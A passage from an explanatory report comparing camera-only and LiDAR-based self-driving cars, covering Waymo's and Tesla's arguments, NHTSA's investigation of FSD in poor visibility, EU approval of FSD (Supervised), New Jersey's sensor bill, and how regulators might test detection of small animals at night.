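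Independent researchers have given Tesla some support. InsideEVs' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree* reported in 2019 that a group at Cornell University favoured cameras. The group had found that much of LiDAR's advantage over cameras came from the format of its data. Existing detectors worked far better when the group converted distances estimated from a pair of cameras into a LiDAR-style point cloud, but they tested this on daytime recordings. When Tesla abandoned radar in 2021, Kilian Weinberger, a member of the group, called its rationale clear. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, which quotes him, describes the decision as controversial because a car with one kind of sensor has no backup.

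The InsideEVs article also quotes Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving project, as saying that "Elon is right". This was a change of mind for Levandowski, who had helped develop cars with LiDAR, but by then he was running a company that sold camera-based driving technology for lorries.

### Does the safety of camera-only cars stop improving?

Dolgov made his claim about a plateau in a talk at Startup School, an event run by the investment firm Y Combinator. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes it at the greatest length. For a company that wants full autonomy and "strongly superhuman performance", he said, "weak sensing" leads to a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". Potter's version has "camera vision setups" in place of "weak sensing" and leaves out the condition about the company's goals. Dolgov's claim was milder. He said a camera-only car might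 roughly match a human driver but wouldn't become many times safer.

He supported this with an argument about reliability, which Electrek summarises. Each added "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90 to 99 per cent or from 99 to 99.9, takes about ten times as much effort as the last. A company may choose the technology that improves fastest at first, assume it will keep improving, and get stuck before the cars are safe enough to remove the driver. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, makes a similar point in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. She says rivals that often rely on cameras reach "90% performance" very quickly, but that this isn't enough without a driver. Motional's cars also carry LiDAR and radar.

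This is almost the same as Musk's local maximum argument, but directed at camera-only systems instead of LiDAR. Each man thinks the other chose an easy start and will get stuck. Waymo's growth counts against Musk's version. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying passengers in four cities, and then opened four more in one day. But Waymo still gathers data and checks its software before opening in a new place, so it has not reached the general system Musk had in mind either.

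Dolgov's evidence in the talk was a set of examples. In a Phoenix dust storm, the LiDAR detected a pedestrian while the camera showed almost nothing. At night, children chased dogs across a street without headlights or street lamps to light them, and only the LiDAR image was clear. This resembles the kitten case and is good evidence that LiDAR sometimes detects what a camera misses. But Waymo chose the examples, and an image that looks black on a screen may contain raw readings that a network could still use. We also can't tell from a few examples how often such cases occur or whether better software is reducing them.

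Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that "the data is clear" and that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras, but it includes no figures comparing cameras alone with a fuller set of sensors. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, described a more relevant test in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). When Waymo trained its models without one or more kinds of sensor, they perceived the road far less well than with all three. This kind of test, called an ablation, is a good way to isolate what a sensor contributes. But Thirumalai gave no numbers, and a network that does worse without LiDAR today may still be improving.

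Waymo has also built a research model, EMMA, that drives from cameras alone. Dolgov said on the podcast that it drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. He blamed the way such a system learns, by imitating human drivers, and said it also needs practice in simulation. The shortfall therefore can't be attributed to the missing LiDAR, and it isn't direct evidence for his claim.

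Waymo has a clear commercial interest here. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour its long head start, and concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but does not settle the debate.

Electrek argues that Tesla's record fits the ceiling Dolgov described, because its Robotaxis have crashed about three times as often as human drivers. But a high crash rate is not a plateau. A plateau means that the rate has stopped falling, and a simple formula shows why that is hard to detect early:

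crash rate = a/n + f

Here n is the amount of training and testing, a is a constant, and f is the rate of crashes that no amount of either can prevent, because the sensors didn't record the necessary information. Multiplying n by ten cuts the first term to a tenth, which matches Dolgov's rule about nines. The car keeps getting safer if f is zero, but otherwise its crash rate levels off at f.

Suppose f is one crash per million miles, and the car now crashes once every 57,000 miles, the estimate for Tesla's early Robotaxis. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, of which the permanent part is about 6 per cent. Doubling n would cut the rate to 9.3 per million miles, or to 8.8 if f were zero. Over two million miles, the difference is about one crash, far too few to distinguish from chance. A plateau at a much higher crash rate would show sooner, but Tesla would still have to publish comparable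 results for several versions of its software before outsiders could see it.

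## What are regulators doing about cameras in poor visibility?

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains that in the European Union, an authority must approve a system before anyone can use it. NHTSA is therefore investigating FSD (Supervised) after a series of crashes, while European governments are still deciding whether to allow it across the bloc. Both cases concern driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible. The proposal most relevant to robotaxis is a New Jersey bill that would require two kinds of sensor besides cameras.

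### Why is NHTSA investigating FSD?

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in which FSD was driving in poor visibility. In the worst, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, publishing a summary of each under the title *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The number of vehicles under investigation had grown from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, largely because the agency added the 2025 and 2026 model years.

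NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras can't see properly. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it added software to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system and suspects that it may miss the problem or warn too late.

The software has to warn the driver about fog before it detects an obstacle, because in thick fog a camera may not detect a stationary lorry until the car is 50 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car travelling at 65 mph needs about 104 metres to stop, so the driver needs at least 3.6 seconds' notice.

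In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

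Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are too few to show how often the software fails, and the true number is probably higher. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency is analysing six more incidents and has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage with FSD on and off, which would allow it to calculate a crash rate.

That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The agency wants to know how quickly FSD recognises poor visibility and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also wants all the material behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that isn't public, which it thinks is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

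In several requests, NHTSA asks Tesla which cars have photon counting, what Tesla's tests of it showed and whether it would have helped in each crash. The answers would be a much better test of Musk's October claim than anything now public, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep them confidential, as it did with its 2025 presentation.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in early October, and as of early December there appears to have been no recall and no decision to close it.

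### Does the investigation cover animals in the dark?

NHTSA's documents don't support Potter's claim that the investigation "overlaps directly" with the problem Musk described. They name glare, fog and airborne dust, and none mentions animals. The July letter defines reduced visibility as conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear", and a footnote gives darkness as an example of something headlights may clear. When the agency asks for detection distances, it lists clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but not night.

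The investigation also covers only the versions of FSD that need a driver. In those cars, a late warning is dangerous because the driver doesn't know to take over until it comes, but the Austin robotaxis have no driver to warn.

Even software that perfectly detected degraded camera visibility would probably not save the kitten, because the cameras work normally on an ordinary dark street and the software would have no fault to report. NHTSA's investigation does apply to seeing animals at night when oncoming headlights dazzle the camera, since light sources are among the conditions it covers.

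The investigation is more useful than Musk's post for the wider argument about cameras because it documents crashes in which camera-only cars failed to detect other vehicles. LiDAR would probably have helped most with glare, and less with dense fog or dust.

Potter also mentions a separate federal inquiry into whether the Cybercab can legally operate without a steering wheel or pedals, which is unrelated to how well the car detects its surroundings.

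### What happened to the European vote?

Popa connected Musk's remark to Europe, writing on 4 October that an EU committee would vote on FSD (Supervised) two days later, but no vote took place. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, had reported on 25 September that the committee would only continue its discussion, for 25 minutes, and could not vote before December.

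The process began on 10 April 2026, when RDW gave the system provisional approval, valid only in the Netherlands. FSD doesn't fully meet the international rules for driver assistance, so Tesla is using Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which allows exceptions for new technology. To qualify, the system must be as safe as one that meets the rules, Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a 2 December article on the German site Notebookcheck.

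Other countries may recognise the Dutch approval individually, and twelve EU states had done so by early December. Approval across the bloc needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states (55 per cent), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's people, so without them Tesla would need almost every other state to meet the population requirement. Germany announced its support for approval on 6 October, the day the committee met. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry had agreed with Tesla that the system could drive up to 10 per cent above the speed limit. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving, because the ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

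Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, which had earlier raised concerns, will also vote in favour. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December. A vote is possible that day. Jakobi writes that the Commission still expects technical changes first. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

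Governments have mostly objected to things other than cameras. Vimal (2026) reports in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* that Sweden's transport authority wanted the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Nordic officials also asked about winter safety at a meeting in May, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Of the reported objections, this is the closest to one about visibility. Tesla has since cut the permitted speeding from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and the driver must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

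In June, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, wrote to ministers asking why their countries should adopt a system that US authorities were investigating for failing to warn drivers. RDW says that the American and European versions use different software and are not directly comparable. A weakness in the cameras would affect both versions, but a fault in the warning software might affect only one.

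RDW based its approval on performance. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving and compared FSD cars with recent Teslas that didn't have the system. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with "no relevant incidents" by the time it published the explanation.

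That record is reassuring for cars with an attentive driver, who can correct the software's mistakes, but it gives little idea of how the software would perform alone. RDW also publishes no separate results for darkness or small animals and doesn't say what makes an incident relevant. ETSC objects that there is no public evidence for RDW's claim that the system improves road safety. A vote in Tesla's favour on 15 December would therefore not establish that its cameras can replace a driver at night, and a vote against might be more about speeding than about the cameras.

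### What would New Jersey require?

New Jersey's bill, S1677 in the state Senate and A3968 in the Assembly, would create a three-year trial of driverless cars. New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) is the version the Senate's transportation committee adopted on 11 May. It would require each car to have a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so the car can avoid them while coming to a safe stop.

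LiDAR and radar are the obvious choices, though the bill doesn't mention either. Thermal cameras might count as one of the two, since the bill doesn't define "sensing modality", but a second set of ordinary cameras probably wouldn't. Tesla's current robotaxis would not qualify.

The clause is meant as a backup for camera failure. A camera that misses a kitten because it blends into the road has not failed, so a car could satisfy the clause without using its extra sensors to find animals in normal driving. But a company that fitted LiDAR would presumably use it all the time, as Waymo does. The bill requires the cars to detect pedestrians but does not mention animals.

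Senators Andrew Zwicker and Gordon Johnson sponsored the bill, and Senator Diegnan co-sponsored it. Zwicker, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, decided to write the bill after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix, according to Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo*. "This is not anti-Tesla", he told The Verge. Supporters say the bill would set strong safety standards, according to Asianet Newsable.

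In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla asks residents to lobby against the bill, arguing that it "specifically bans Tesla" and should be made "technology-neutral". The bill names no company, but Tesla is right about its effect on the company's current cars. Tesla also points out that human error contributes to more than 94 per cent of serious crashes. That figure indicates how many crashes a very good automated driver could prevent, but it isn't evidence that Tesla has built one.

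The bill would restrict Waymo too. It limits driverless taxis to "designated highways" and keeps all cars in the trial out of school zones, construction zones and areas where drivers often hit pedestrians. It also calls for manual controls that let a human driver take over, which could exclude the Cybercab even if Tesla added LiDAR and radar.

Alvarez's *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet* (2026) reported on 9 July that committees in both chambers had advanced the bill. The Verge's *The robotaxi law that could ban Tesla* expected a vote later in the year. The bill was still pending in early October, and there appears to be no report of a final vote since. The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* says New Jersey would be the first state with such a requirement. OECD's *New Jersey Bill Threatens Tesla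 Robotaxi Deployment Over Sensor Safety Concerns* (2026) mentions pending legislation in New York, the only similar proposal that has come to light. That page is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of what the New York proposal contains.

### Should the law name sensors or set a standard?

A sensor requirement is easy to enforce, because an inspector can check a car before it carries anyone. It also guards against conditions that impair every camera at once, such as fog. More cameras don't help much in those conditions, however good the software is. Because LiDAR is now much cheaper, the requirement costs a robotaxi company far less than it would have ten years ago.

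But requiring certain sensors doesn't ensure that a car uses them well. The Waymo that killed KitKat had cameras, LiDAR and radar. The Camry did far better than the Accord in AAA's night tests, though both had a camera and radar. New Jersey's clause also sets no minimum range or resolution for the extra sensors, so a company could meet it with fairly poor ones. If cameras alone become good enough, the clause will keep safe camera-only cars off the road until legislators change it.

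Tesla's preferred alternative, a rule based on outcomes, avoids these problems but is hard to apply to a new service. The United States has about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better. Tesla would need more than eight years to drive that far at its best weekly mileage so far. Waymo has already driven further, so a strict outcome standard could favour it as much as a sensor requirement does.

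A short trial proves much less. New Jersey's bill also requires a company to complete 50,000 miles in the state without a major at-fault incident before removing the driver. A car that causes one such incident every 50,000 miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing, and a higher one if the human at the wheel prevents some of the incidents. That is a reasonable argument for requiring backup sensors as well.

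Regulators can test a specific ability much more quickly than overall safety. They could drive a car at 30 mph towards a grey, kitten-sized dummy on an unlit track and record whether it stops. If the car stops in all 60 runs, its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 5 per cent. If it stops in all 300 runs, the rate is probably below 1 per cent. At five minutes each, 300 runs would take 25 hours, or a few nights.

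Such a test would let Tesla use cameras and Waymo use LiDAR. The testers would have to vary the dummy's shape, shade and position so that a company couldn't train its software to recognise one dummy. They would also need runs with tar seams and plastic bags on the road, because otherwise a car that brakes for everything would pass.
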